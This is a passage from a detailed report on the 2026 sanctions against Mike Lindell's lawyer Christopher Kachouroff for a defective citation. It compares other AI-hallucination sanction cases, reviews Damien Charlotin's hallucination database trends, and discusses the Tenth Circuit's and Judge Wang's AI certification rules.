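She wrote that she could have dismissed one reference to the Tenth Circuit as a typing error, but the lawyers made the same mistake twice in one sentence, in the text and in the brackets after the citation. The repetition makes a typing error unlikely. It is weaker evidence against other human mistakes, since a lawyer who wrongly believed that the case came from the Tenth Circuit would probably write that in both places. Kachouroff's remark about Tenth Circuit precedent suggests how this could happen.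 Someone who takes notes on a passage about the Tenth Circuit's decisions may later attribute the passage itself to the Tenth Circuit.

Ordinary citation typos look different. In her March order, Wang cited pages "155–56" of *Capital Solutions*, a decision that begins on page 1149. She had evidently dropped a digit, an error that would not mislead anyone about the law.

Wang also pointed out that the February 2025 brief had the same kind of error, giving the correct volume and page number but the wrong court. She called this a form of hallucination that had already occurred in the case. The similarity suggests that AI may have caused the later error too, since Kachouroff had admitted running a draft of the earlier brief through AI. But the same two lawyers signed both briefs, and if they habitually didn't check court names, they would have missed such errors whether a program or a person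 made them.

Wang's remaining reason was Kachouroff's credibility. In 2025 he had sworn that he did not rely on AI "to do legal research or find cases". Now he said that he had done that research with Westlaw, which he listed as an exception to his denial of using generative AI. He also described the earlier mistake as an "AI generated error in a draft pleading". These statements are not flatly contradictory, since he might have changed his methods between the two briefs and had already admitted at the April 2025 hearing that AI had been used on the draft, but Wang could still reasonably find them unreassuring.

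The exception for Westlaw also weakens his defence. Stanford HAI found hallucinations in Westlaw's AI research tool in 2024, so a lawyer who used only Westlaw could still have received a wrong answer from AI. But Westlaw displays the name of the court with each decision, so anyone who opened *Capital Solutions* there would have seen that it came from Kansas.

The evidence doesn't establish what caused the citation error. Wang said she suspected AI, but she did not find that Kachouroff had used it to write the brief. LawSnap's *Judge Fines Lindell Lawyer $5K for 2nd False Case Citation*, an unsigned summary, slightly overstates her position when it reports that she rejected his explanation of human error.

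### Why the cause did not matter

Wang based the violation on Kachouroff's failure to reasonably review the brief before filing it, which she inferred from how obvious the mistake was and how prominently it appeared on the first page. "Regardless of whether or not generative AI was used," she wrote, a seasoned attorney should not make this type of error. The error was also material, because presenting a trial court's ruling as binding authority misrepresents how much weight the judge must give it.

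This is the sounder basis for the fine. To find that AI was responsible, the judge would have needed the research history or drafts of the brief, and probably another round of the inquiry that had produced so much contradictory evidence in 2025. Rule 11 required none of that. Kachouroff's best factual point was that he had made the mistake himself, but this would not have helped him even if she had believed it.

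### The fine

Wang fined Kachouroff $5,000, which she called a "moderately increased" sanction and considered sufficient to deter him and lawyers in a similar position. LawSnap reports that his firm is also liable for the fine, and that Wang considered other judges' fines of up to $15,000 over invented cases.

He had shared a $3,000 fine with his firm for nearly thirty defective citations, at least three of them fabricated. Wang now fined him $5,000 for a single defective citation to a real case. The larger fine makes sense only as a penalty for repetition, and she described the error as the latest in "a pattern". Her decision therefore doesn't show that she would fine a lawyer with a clean record for one misattribution, and her comment about typing errors suggests that she might not.

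### Why there was no bar referral

Wang decided not to report Kachouroff to the Virginia bar. She relied on his statement that he had stepped back from "active trial-level litigation" because of ill health and did not intend to return to the trial work he had done for 25 years. He said he would only finish his existing obligations, including the sanctions proceedings, and serve in a limited role as local counsel in one other case.

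This makes practical sense, since a lawyer who has stopped trying cases is less likely to file another bad brief. But Kachouroff did not say that he was giving up his licence, and his stated intention does not bind him as a disciplinary order would. Lawyers also file briefs in appeals and give advice outside court, where careless citations can do just as much harm.

He had described his health problems in a second affidavit and asked Wang to keep it from the public. She agreed to keep the medical details private but ordered him to file a public version of the rest, because he was relying on the affidavit to avoid a penalty.

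### Why DeMaster and FrankSpeech paid nothing

In March, Wang proposed to hold DeMaster and FrankSpeech liable for the $5,000 along with Kachouroff. In May she fined neither, according to LawSnap, which gives no reason. LawSnap's summary misdates the decision by a day, but on this point it is consistent with the other evidence. Keckley mentions only one sanctioned attorney, and the extracts in Reason concern only Kachouroff's conduct and licence and do not include Wang's reasons for not fining the other two.

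An obvious legal reason not to fine FrankSpeech is that Rule 11 limits fines on clients for their lawyers' legal arguments. Wang may have recognised this after March, or FrankSpeech may have pointed it out in its response.

It is harder to explain why DeMaster was not fined. Her withdrawal can't be the reason unless Wang changed her mind about it. DeMaster may have shown that she had little to do with the citation, though she had signed the brief. Wang may also have considered the $4,000 that DeMaster was ordered to pay in Wisconsin in September 2025, after she signed the August brief. Both are guesses. It is also not known whether Wang dropped the idea of referring DeMaster to the Wisconsin bar or dealt with it separately.

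### The appeal against the verdict

Lindell and FrankSpeech appealed the main case to the Tenth Circuit, to which their lawyers had twice wrongly attributed other courts' rulings. In their opening brief, filed in June 2026, they asked the court to enter judgment for them on all of Coomer's claims. Law & Crime describes two main arguments, both of which Wang had rejected in March.

The first is that Section 230 makes FrankSpeech immune. The company compares itself to YouTube and says it "merely hosts and livestreams" other people's content. Wang answered that a company acts through its agents. Lindell founded FrankSpeech, hosted his own show there and was the only person shown to have any real control over it, so a jury could treat what he said on its broadcasts as the company's own speech. She applied similar reasoning to David Clements, who spoke at Lindell's Cyber Symposium. FrankSpeech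 had sponsored, promoted and streamed the event, and its logo was on the stage backdrop.

Lindell and FrankSpeech object that no online provider would keep its immunity under such a standard. Their case is stronger on Clements than on Lindell, because a guest speaker is less plausibly the company's agent than its founder is. But Clements made only one of the three statements for which the jury held FrankSpeech liable, so winning on that statement would still leave the company liable for Lindell's two. Law & Crime mentions only Clements's statement when it explains the company's liability, which makes the Section 230 argument look stronger than it is.

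The other argument is about actual malice. The jurors declined to award punitive damages against Lindell because they did not find that he had acted wilfully and wantonly. He argues that they therefore can't have found that he recklessly disregarded the truth. Wang answered that disregard for whether a statement is true differs from disregard for the harm it may do, and that Coomer had to prove actual malice only by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that punitive damages require. Jurors could therefore have been sure enough to find actual malice but not to award punitive damages. The appeal brief acknowledges the higher standard for punitive damages, which makes the supposed contradiction in the verdict hard to establish.

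There is no sign that the Tenth Circuit had ruled by early December 2026, or that Kachouroff had appealed the $5,000 fine. Both sets of fines would probably stand even if Lindell won completely, because the lawyers were fined for how they prepared their briefs.

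## Why NPR called it the most prominent case

### What NPR reported

On 3 April 2026, the American public radio network NPR published a story about lawyers and AI that opened with the first fines imposed on Kachouroff and DeMaster, who then had five days left to answer Wang's second order to show cause. In *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, Kaste (2026) called theirs "the most prominent case" in a year when courts were penalising more and more lawyers for AI errors, but added that "as a cautionary tale, it doesn't seem to have had much effect".

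Kaste wrote that the lawyers were fined $3,000 each for filing "briefs" with fictitious citations, but Wang fined them over a single brief, filed in February 2025. He also did not mention the order to show cause that Wang had issued nine days before his story. It would have been his best evidence, because Wang wrote in it that the first fines seemed to have had little effect on the same two lawyers. He relied instead on newer cases involving other lawyers and on a researcher's rising worldwide count.

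Kaste gave no reason for the label and no figures on coverage. NPR had already called the case "high-profile" and "a stark warning" in a July 2025 headline. Its member stations also republish its work. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* is the same text as Kaste's report, so the label's appearance on several websites reflects one reporter's judgement.

### Why the case drew attention

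NPR probably called the case the most prominent because of Lindell himself. Millions of Americans knew him from MyPillow's television advertisements and later as an ally of Donald Trump, while hardly anyone outside the legal profession had heard of his lawyers. Kaste names neither of them. The Independent also identified them only by their client in its July 2025 headline, *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO fined thousands over error-strewn AI court filing*.

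The suit was also about the 2020 presidential election, which gave political reporters a reason to follow it. Some of them did not distinguish Lindell's claims about the election from the statements about Coomer that the jury was judging. The Independent, for example, wrote that the jury found Lindell liable for defamation "after falsely claiming the 2020 presidential election was rigged".

The timing also helped. Wang fined the lawyers three weeks after the verdict, so newsrooms already had the background and could present the fines as the next episode in a story that included her April 2025 order. A sanctions order in an obscure contract dispute usually gets one day of attention at most, often only from the legal press.

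The hearing also produced dialogue that readers could follow without legal training. The Independent reprinted Kachouroff's answers about running his draft through AI and not checking the citations himself, and quoted Wang's remark in July that the court "derives no joy from sanctioning attorneys who appear before it". Most lawyers caught with false citations explain themselves in writing, which is much harder to turn into a story.

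Colorado newspapers and public radio reported on the brief, as did legal news services, the American Bar Association's magazine, NPR and a British newspaper. Not all of this was separate reporting, since The Independent took its account of the fines partly from The Colorado Sun. *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026), from Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, still used the $3,000 fines as its first national example on 5 June 2026, four weeks after Wang had fined Kachouroff a larger sum.

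In the Wisconsin case, *Pelishek*, the same two lawyers made the same kinds of errors, and the judge fined DeMaster $4,000, more than she had to pay in Denver. Kaste does not mention the case. It had no famous client and no connection to a presidential election, and without these, news outlets are much less likely to follow one another in covering a sanctions order, however bad the brief.

### Rivals for the label

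*Mata v. Avianca*, the ChatGPT case about an airline passenger's knee injury, may still be better known among lawyers than *Coomer v. Lindell*, but it dates from 2023 and NPR's claim was about 2025. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, an opinion on fake citations for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Bush (2026) cited *Mata* several times but did not cite *Coomer*. One opinion is weak evidence, but a case can be famous with the public without becoming a leading precedent, and Wang's July 2025 order in *Coomer* mostly applied settled law.

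The strongest rivals from 2025 involved large law firms, which have the staff and databases to check every citation. In May 2025, a special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case) ordered two firms, including the international firm K&L Gates, to pay $31,100 in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a comparison of such cases by a company that sells legal data, $26,100 of this covered the special master's fees, and the rest went to the insurer. He did not penalise any individual lawyer.

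In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed lawyers from the case. They worked for Butler Snow, a large Southern firm defending the state's former prisons chief.

A law firm's manager would probably learn more from either case than from Lindell's, because they show that size and money don't prevent the problem. But neither gave a general reporter much to write about. State Farm is a household name, but the other side filed the false citations. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of these cases, so Kaste's label can't be checked exactly, but it is probably right as a description of what the general public had heard about.

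Another candidate is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in which a court found that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. A government lawyer doing this is arguably more newsworthy than a private one, but the order came out after Kaste's story.

### How severe the fines were

Other courts had already imposed much harsher penalties than Wang when Kaste wrote, and several have done so since, so the case's prominence is a poor guide to how severe its fines were. The table compares her first fines with some of the heaviest penalties of 2025 and 2026.

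| Case | Court and date | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | Federal trial court, Colorado, July 2025 | $6,000 in fines |
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* | Federal trial court, Florida, July 2025 | $85,567.75 in legal fees; dismissal of four suits, which the client could file again |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Federal trial court, Alabama, 2025 | Removal of lawyers from the case |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal trial court, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $15,500 fine; $94,704.38 in legal fees; permanent dismissal of the client's claims |
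| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | $30,000 in fines; the other side's full legal fees and double costs; referral to the chief judge for possible discipline |
| *Prososki v. Regan* | Nebraska Supreme Court, March 2026 | Dismissal of the client's appeal; referral of the lawyer for discipline |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Six-month suspension from practising before that court |
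| Discipline of Arleesha Wilson | Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

### The Oregon winery case

Kaste reported that a federal court "may have set a record" by ordering an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In that case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers over the family winery. The full amount was $110,204.38, which the judge divided between two lawyers. Counting the $15,500 fine as $15,000 gives Kaste's figure, and ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* does report the fine as "about $15,000". The record seems to have stood until at least October 2026, when Vaquill AI found that it was still the largest monetary penalty among the American entries in the best-known database of such cases, with *ByoPlanet* next.

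Stephen Brigandi, Couvrette's California lawyer, filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar's blog NWSidebar, notes that Clarke considered both the conduct and his remedies extreme.

But his fine was not extreme by Wang's standard. It comes to about $5,200 per brief, and she had imposed $6,000 in total for one. Clarke borrowed a price list from a state appeals court decision, Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, which charges $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. At those prices, the three fabricated cases and two false quotations that Wang named in the February 2025 brief would have cost $3,500. (The bill would be much higher if a court priced all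 of the nearly thirty defects.)

Legal fees account for the rest of the Oregon total. Much of the gap between Oregon and Denver comes from what the opposing lawyers did. The brothers' lawyers spotted the first two fake cases, reported them in their brief, and later asked for sanctions, so Clarke could make Couvrette's side pay for the work this had caused. Coomer's lawyers had made no such request. OPB and Frost (2026), in *Unethical AI use in legal filings on the rise in Oregon*, both describe the whole Oregon sum as a fine, which makes the gap look like a difference in how angry the judges were.

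Clarke also had a principled reason for adding fees. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the penalty for citing a fake case might decide that it is worth paying. This is a fair criticism of any small, predictable fine, including Wang's.

Clarke ordered Brigandi to pay 85% of the fees and Timothy Murphy to pay the other 15%. Murphy was the Oregon lawyer whom the local rules required on the case because Brigandi wasn't licensed there. He had not signed the briefs and said he knew nothing of the fake cases until the other side emailed him. Clarke accepted that a local lawyer doesn't ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations, but held that Murphy had wilfully broken the rule by exercising no oversight at all. The case for liability was much easier in Denver, where Wang fined two people who had both signed and worked on the brief.

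Couvrette may have lost the most. She had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal, and Clarke dismissed her claims without deciding whether they had merit. Neither she nor Brigandi responded to evidence that she had probably used AI to write the briefs herself. Thiele (2026), in *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*, adds that the plaintiffs had already been warned that they could lose the case for breaking local rules.

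Clarke did not fine her, because he applied the limit on fining clients that Wang had apparently overlooked when she proposed to fine FrankSpeech. Lindell got off lightly by comparison, since no one has shown that he lost a claim or defence because of the February 2025 brief.

In June 2026, the court ordered Brigandi to explain why it should not hold him in contempt for failing to pay the $15,500. The next month, he asked the court to drop the sanctions, saying that he had never used AI and citing his poor health.

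### The Sixth Circuit's $30,000

In *Whiting*, two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, were appealing rulings in lawsuits that grew out of a city fireworks show. Bush counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in their briefs, close to the number of defects in the February 2025 brief. In one citation that resembles *Perkins*, the lawyers cited a real unpublished Sixth Circuit decision, *Jones v. Hamilton County*, but gave it the volume and page number of unrelated Tenth Circuit cases.

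The Sixth Circuit fined each lawyer $15,000, five times the fine Wang had imposed on Kachouroff and DeMaster each. Bush chose that amount because the misconduct ran through three appeals rather than one case, and because he thought the steady flow of new cases showed that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate".

The lawyers had also made their situation worse. Both had been in trouble before over their honesty with courts, and a federal court in Tennessee had suspended Irion for five years during these appeals. When the Sixth Circuit asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations, Irion and Egli refused to say. They claimed the order was void because the clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassing them.

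Kachouroff and DeMaster seem fairly cooperative by comparison, since they answered Wang's questions and handed over their drafts. So a good part of the difference between the $3,000 and $15,000 fines comes from how the lawyers responded to the court rather than from the citations.

The lawyers in *Whiting* owe more than the $30,000, because they must also pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals. But *Whiting* may not belong on a list of AI penalties. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations.

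### Suspensions and a reprimand

Suspension can hurt a lawyer far more than a fine, because it stops them earning. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, attributed the severity of its six-month suspension in *Lnu v. Blanche* to a "repeated failure of candor". Arleesha Wilson, the Cleveland lawyer in the table, was suspended indefinitely after being dishonest about four AI-invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments, so the fake cases were only part of the reason for her suspension.

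Colorado had suspended a lawyer over false citations from ChatGPT well before Wang's ruling. Zachariah Crabill, who had blamed an intern for the citations, received a suspension of a year and a day in November 2023 and had to serve 90 days of it, according to Vaquill AI. Unlike Kachouroff and DeMaster, Crabill was a Colorado lawyer, so the state could discipline him.

Judges don't always punish the worst misconduct most heavily. The court in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* found that Renfer had acted knowingly and had not been candid, which is much worse than the carelessness Wang found in *Coomer*. But it gave him only a public reprimand because his career had already suffered.

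### The Nebraska lawyer who also blamed a draft

Greg Lake's case is the closest to the Lindell lawyers' in how he explained the false citations. Lake, an Omaha lawyer, had filed the brief for Jason Regan in a divorce appeal. In February 2026 he told the Nebraska Supreme Court that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. He denied using AI, Kaste reported.

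The Nebraska Supreme Court judges did not believe Lake's explanation. In *Prososki v. Regan* on 20 March, they unanimously threw out the brief and Regan's appeal, and referred Lake's conduct to the state's Counsel for Discipline. Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (2026) reports that they found at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) quotes them calling the brief only "potentially AI-generated". Like Wang in May 2026, they did not need to decide where the errors came from.

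Local coverage often says that 57 of the brief's 63 citations were defective. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) put the figure in a sub-heading on 9 April. The figure came from the opposing lawyer, according to Vaquill AI. The court's own chart lists 20 problem authorities and labels four of them fictitious cases.

The Nebraska Supreme Court apparently suspended Lake's licence in mid-April. Jimenez (2026), in *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI Hallucinations in Divorce Brief*, dates the suspension to 16 April and reports that Lake had by then admitted in an affidavit that he used AI. This account may not be fully reliable, because it relies on a local television station and its breakdown of the errors doesn't match the court's chart. It is not clear how long the suspension lasted or how the disciplinary case ended.

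Kachouroff and DeMaster told a similar story to a sceptical judge and kept their licences. They had more documents to support it than Lake seems to have had, and Kachouroff had admitted using AI when Wang asked. The type of court also mattered, because Nebraska's Supreme Court oversees the state's lawyers and could itself suspend Lake.

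## Fake citations and court rules since the fines

Kaste doubted that the Lindell fines had worked as a cautionary tale, largely because of figures from Damien Charlotin, who keeps the best-known database of court decisions on AI hallucinations. Charlotin had found 206 cases by 10 July 2025, three days after Wang fined Kachouroff and DeMaster, NPR reported that week. By 3 April 2026, when Kaste's story appeared, the total was more than 1,200, about 800 of them from US courts. That is an average of about 3.7 new cases a day.

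Fake citations kept appearing in court filings after the fines, and Kachouroff himself filed another brief with a defective citation a month later. The fines may still have deterred some people. Charlotin's count can't show whether there would have been more cases without the fines, either for the months when cases were increasing or for later in 2026, when they began to fall.

### What the database counts and misses

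Charlotin teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in legal work, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. Some of the database's early growth therefore probably reflects that he had only recently started looking for cases.

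The database lists court decisions, not briefs. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls judgment calls. A decision can count even if the court imposed no penalty, although Kaste describes the database as a tally of courts "sanctioning people". Wang's July 2025 order clearly qualifies. Her May 2026 decision is borderline because she suspected AI but did not find that Kachouroff had used it.

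The database omits false citations that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but ignores. Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases, because courts and parties find the subject embarrassing. The February 2025 brief could easily have gone unrecorded if Wang had not checked it herself. Charlotin also finds American cases more easily because US court records are more accessible, so the US share of about two-thirds is weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

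Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found the same for the American cases in October 2025, in an analysis excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog. People without a lawyer have probably never heard of *Coomer v. Lindell* and have no licence to lose, so the total could rise even if every lawyer in the country had become more careful.

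The most serious gap is the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. If people filed 100,000 such documents in one year and 300,000 in the next, and courts found fake citations in 500 and then in 1,000, the count would double but the share of bad filings would fall from 0.5% to 0.33%. AI use is certainly growing. Hicks cites a Law360 survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The increase Kaste reported is therefore compatible with lawyers checking their citations more often than before.

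### The fall in 2026

Charlotin told Kaste in April 2026 that the rate of cases was still increasing, and that ten cases had recently come from ten different courts in a single day. In November, Robert reported in the ABA Journal that cases had been falling all year, which does not necessarily contradict Charlotin's account.

The table shows how the database grew. The June figure comes from a blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), the October figure from Vaquill AI, and the November figure from Robert.

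| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 3 April 2026 | More than 1,200 | 3.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | Up to 5.6 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

These rates depend on when Charlotin added cases. Robert also reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These figures seem to go by the date of the court's decision, because they imply a total of 2,217 cases by the end of September, more than the database listed ten days later.

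Subtracting the four figures from 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Even if courts had decided all of them in the last nine months of 2025, the average would be 3.4 a day, compared with 5.1 a day in the first quarter of 2026. Charlotin was therefore right in April that the rate had gone up. He spoke just after the busiest quarter of the year so far.

The decline since then is probably smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures imply about 1,400 decisions by the end of March, but Kaste's total a few days later was "more than 1,200", so Charlotin must have found up to 200 afterwards. He will presumably find more from the summer and autumn. The figure of 117 is especially likely to grow, because it covers the most recent decisions and a period of less than eight weeks. The fall from 462 to 376, about 19%, is more reliable.

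It also may not be happening everywhere. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected UK cases. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) put the total at 76 on 3 September, and it had reached 100 by 28 October, when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The total rose by almost a third in eight weeks, though more thorough searching could account for some of the increase.

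### Whether the fines had anything to do with it

Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Shirley Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, adds that he also credits greater awareness of hallucinations. Neither article says he credits fines, but his explanation doesn't rule them out, because some of that awareness must come from news stories about fined lawyers.

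Better models are a plausible explanation, but not a simple one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT's rate of false case citations rose between mid-2024 and late 2025, though newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Search also prevents invented cases better than it prevents misdescriptions of real ones. If tools now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of bad briefs.

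The number of cases fell in the quarter after March 2026, when the Sixth Circuit's $30,000 in fines and the last part of the Oregon penalty came. This is weak evidence that heavy fines deter fake citations, because decisions come months after the filings they concern (more than four months for the February 2025 brief and more than seven for the August one). Many of the second-quarter decisions must therefore have dealt with briefs filed before those penalties. AI tools were also changing over the same period.

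No published study seems to have examined whether penalties reduce false citations. Charlotin's data, which anyone can download, would allow a rough test. Lawyers and people representing themselves use many of the same AI tools, but fines and bar referrals threaten lawyers much more. If penalties were driving the decline, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people representing themselves. Better tools would be the more likely cause if both kinds of cases fell at the same rate. The comparison would also need an estimate of how quickly AI use was growing in each group.

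Charlotin thinks the problem is fairly small. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His view is a little more credible because he offers a citation checker, Pelaikan, with paid plans, which gives him a commercial reason to make the problem sound worse.

### How the Tenth Circuit has treated fake citations

The Tenth Circuit hears appeals from Colorado's federal court, including Lindell's. It dealt with at least four cases of actual or apparent AI misuse between December 2025 and March 2026. Its responses ranged from a warning to dismissal.

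The harshest sanction came on 3 December 2025 in *Moore v. City of Del City*, a discrimination case. The Tenth Circuit (2025) upheld the ruling against Moore and, as an alternative ground, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. It also imposed a condition on Moore's future filings. The dismissal made little practical difference because Moore had already lost on the merits.

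The decision in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* followed on 9 February 2026, and Wang cited it when she proposed the second fine. Kusmin Amarsingh, the Maryland lawyer, was trying to revive her own $15 million racial discrimination suit, according to *10th Circ. Ends Civil Rights Suit, Sanctions Atty For AI Errors* (Sawicki, 2026). When the court ordered her to explain the problems in her brief, she admitted that ChatGPT had supplied seven nonexistent cases.

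Her explanation, quoted in the Denver Gazette, is a good description of how this happens. She would make an argument and ask AI for a Tenth Circuit case to support it. "AI returned a 10th Circuit sounding case name," she wrote, along with a supporting argument attributed to the invented case. She assumed the output was accurate and didn't check it.

Judge Harris Hartz called Amarsingh's failings "quite serious", but the court acknowledged her remorse and rejected the appeal on its merits rather than dismissing it as a punishment. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* reports that the $1,000 she had to pay went to the other side. The court relied on Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which covers frivolous appeals and lets a court compensate the opponent, something Wang could not do for Coomer. The test under Rule 38 is objective,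 according to Bloomberg Government, as it was under Rule 11 in Wang's court, so Amarsingh's lack of intent to mislead was not a defence.

The court was more lenient in two other cases. On 11 February, the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a litigant named Dodds about "what appears to be his misuse" of generative AI. On 24 March, the day before Wang proposed fining Kachouroff $5,000, the Tenth Circuit (2026) gave the same warning to a man named Biglow over a reply brief and several motions. These decisions did not give lawyers a clear idea of the penalty for a fake citation.

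### The new rule

The Tenth Circuit proposed a rule on AI in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents nobody had checked properly. The public had until 18 October to comment, and few people did.

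The Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*, the page where the court posts its rules, shows that it published the final version on 20 November and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will be the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with such a rule. The most detailed account of the contents is РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), by a Russian legal news agency that drew on Reuters and the court's documents. Lawyers may still use AI, but they must certify that a human has checked the filing. So must people representing themselves. The check has to confirm that:

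- every authority cited exists;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- the decisions cited support the arguments made;
- the filing complies with procedural and ethical rules.

Anyone who carried out these required checks would have caught every type of defect in the February 2025 brief, including the invented *Perkins*, the false quotation from *Pure* and the misuse of *Perrin*. They would also have caught the wrong court and the wrong holding in the August 2025 brief.

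As a penalty, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose a fine, make the offender pay the other side's costs and legal fees, or start disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, suspension or disbarment from the court. РАПСИ reports that the court can act on its own or at an opponent's request, and can penalize the lawyer, the client or both. According to InternetUA, waiver and striking are new, while lawyers already risked the other penalties.

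Waiver could be a stronger deterrent than a modest fine, because a lawyer who cites a fake case may lose the argument it was meant to support. But the client bears most of that loss, and one who knew as little about the AI tools as Lindell apparently did could lose an appeal under the new rule.

The rule covers only documents filed in the Tenth Circuit, not briefs filed in Wang's court. It applies to any documents Lindell's side files in his appeal after 1 January.

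Wang has had her own requirement since 1 December 2025, less than five months after the first fines. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing to include a certification about whether generative AI was used, signed by everyone who helped draft it. If AI wrote any of the text, the signers must certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations refer to "actual non-fictitious cases". Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certification, but the party can correct it and file again. One of her sample certifications names ChatGPT and states that the client consented to its use.

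Requiring every drafter to sign would have helped in *Coomer*, where Wang could not tell which lawyer had introduced the fake cases. But her wording on citations is narrower than the Tenth Circuit's. *Hassan* and *Capital Solutions* are "actual non-fictitious cases", so only the general promise of accuracy would cover the errors involving them, and only in text written by AI.

### Certification and labelling

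The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certification rule in 2023. Filers would have ticked a box to say either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis", according to the Texas Lawbook. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were sufficient.

Kachouroff would probably have signed another certificate without hesitation. His signature on each of the two defective briefs was already a certificate under Rule 11, and he swore in April 2025 that he always verified his citations before filing. In September 2026, a federal judge in California ordered a lawyer to explain false quotations in three documents after she had declared under penalty of perjury that she had used AI only in limited ways or not at all, according to Mealey's *Judge: Lawyer Must Explain Errors After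 Claiming AI Didn’t Draft Documents* (2026). National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* adds that courts can discover a breach only after the document has been filed.

Certification may help people who represent themselves more than it helps experienced lawyers. Many self-represented litigants have never read Rule 11, and a form telling them to check that each case exists could prevent an honest mistake. They also account for most of the known fake-citation cases, so helping them is the better argument for the Tenth Circuit's rule.

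Labelling rules require filers to disclose that they used AI, sometimes in detail. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, for example, may order a party to name the tool and identify the passages it generated (*Standing Order 26-01*, 2026). Kaste says that labels are meant to help courts decide which briefs to double-check and to keep human and machine writing distinct.

Joe Patrice, a former lawyer who is senior editor of the legal news site Above the Law, told Kaste that such rules are well-intentioned but will soon be "swamped as useless". He argued that AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use, so a lawyer who followed the rules carefully would have to label everything. If every brief carried the same label, it wouldn't help judges decide which ones to check.

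Patrice's objection is convincing, and it applies to part of Wang's order as well. The order also covers AI used in "preparing" a filing, while her sample certifications mention only AI used to "draft" it. A lawyer in the position of Kachouroff, who said he used only Westlaw's AI for the August 2025 brief, and only for research, might not know which one to sign. A requirement to check every citation avoids this problem because it applies wherever the citation came from.

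Outright bans are similarly hard to define. National Law Review criticises a federal judge in Illinois for forbidding lawyers to use AI to "draft memoranda", because a lawyer could still use it for research and then write the memorandum unaided.

### Larger fines, bar referrals and training

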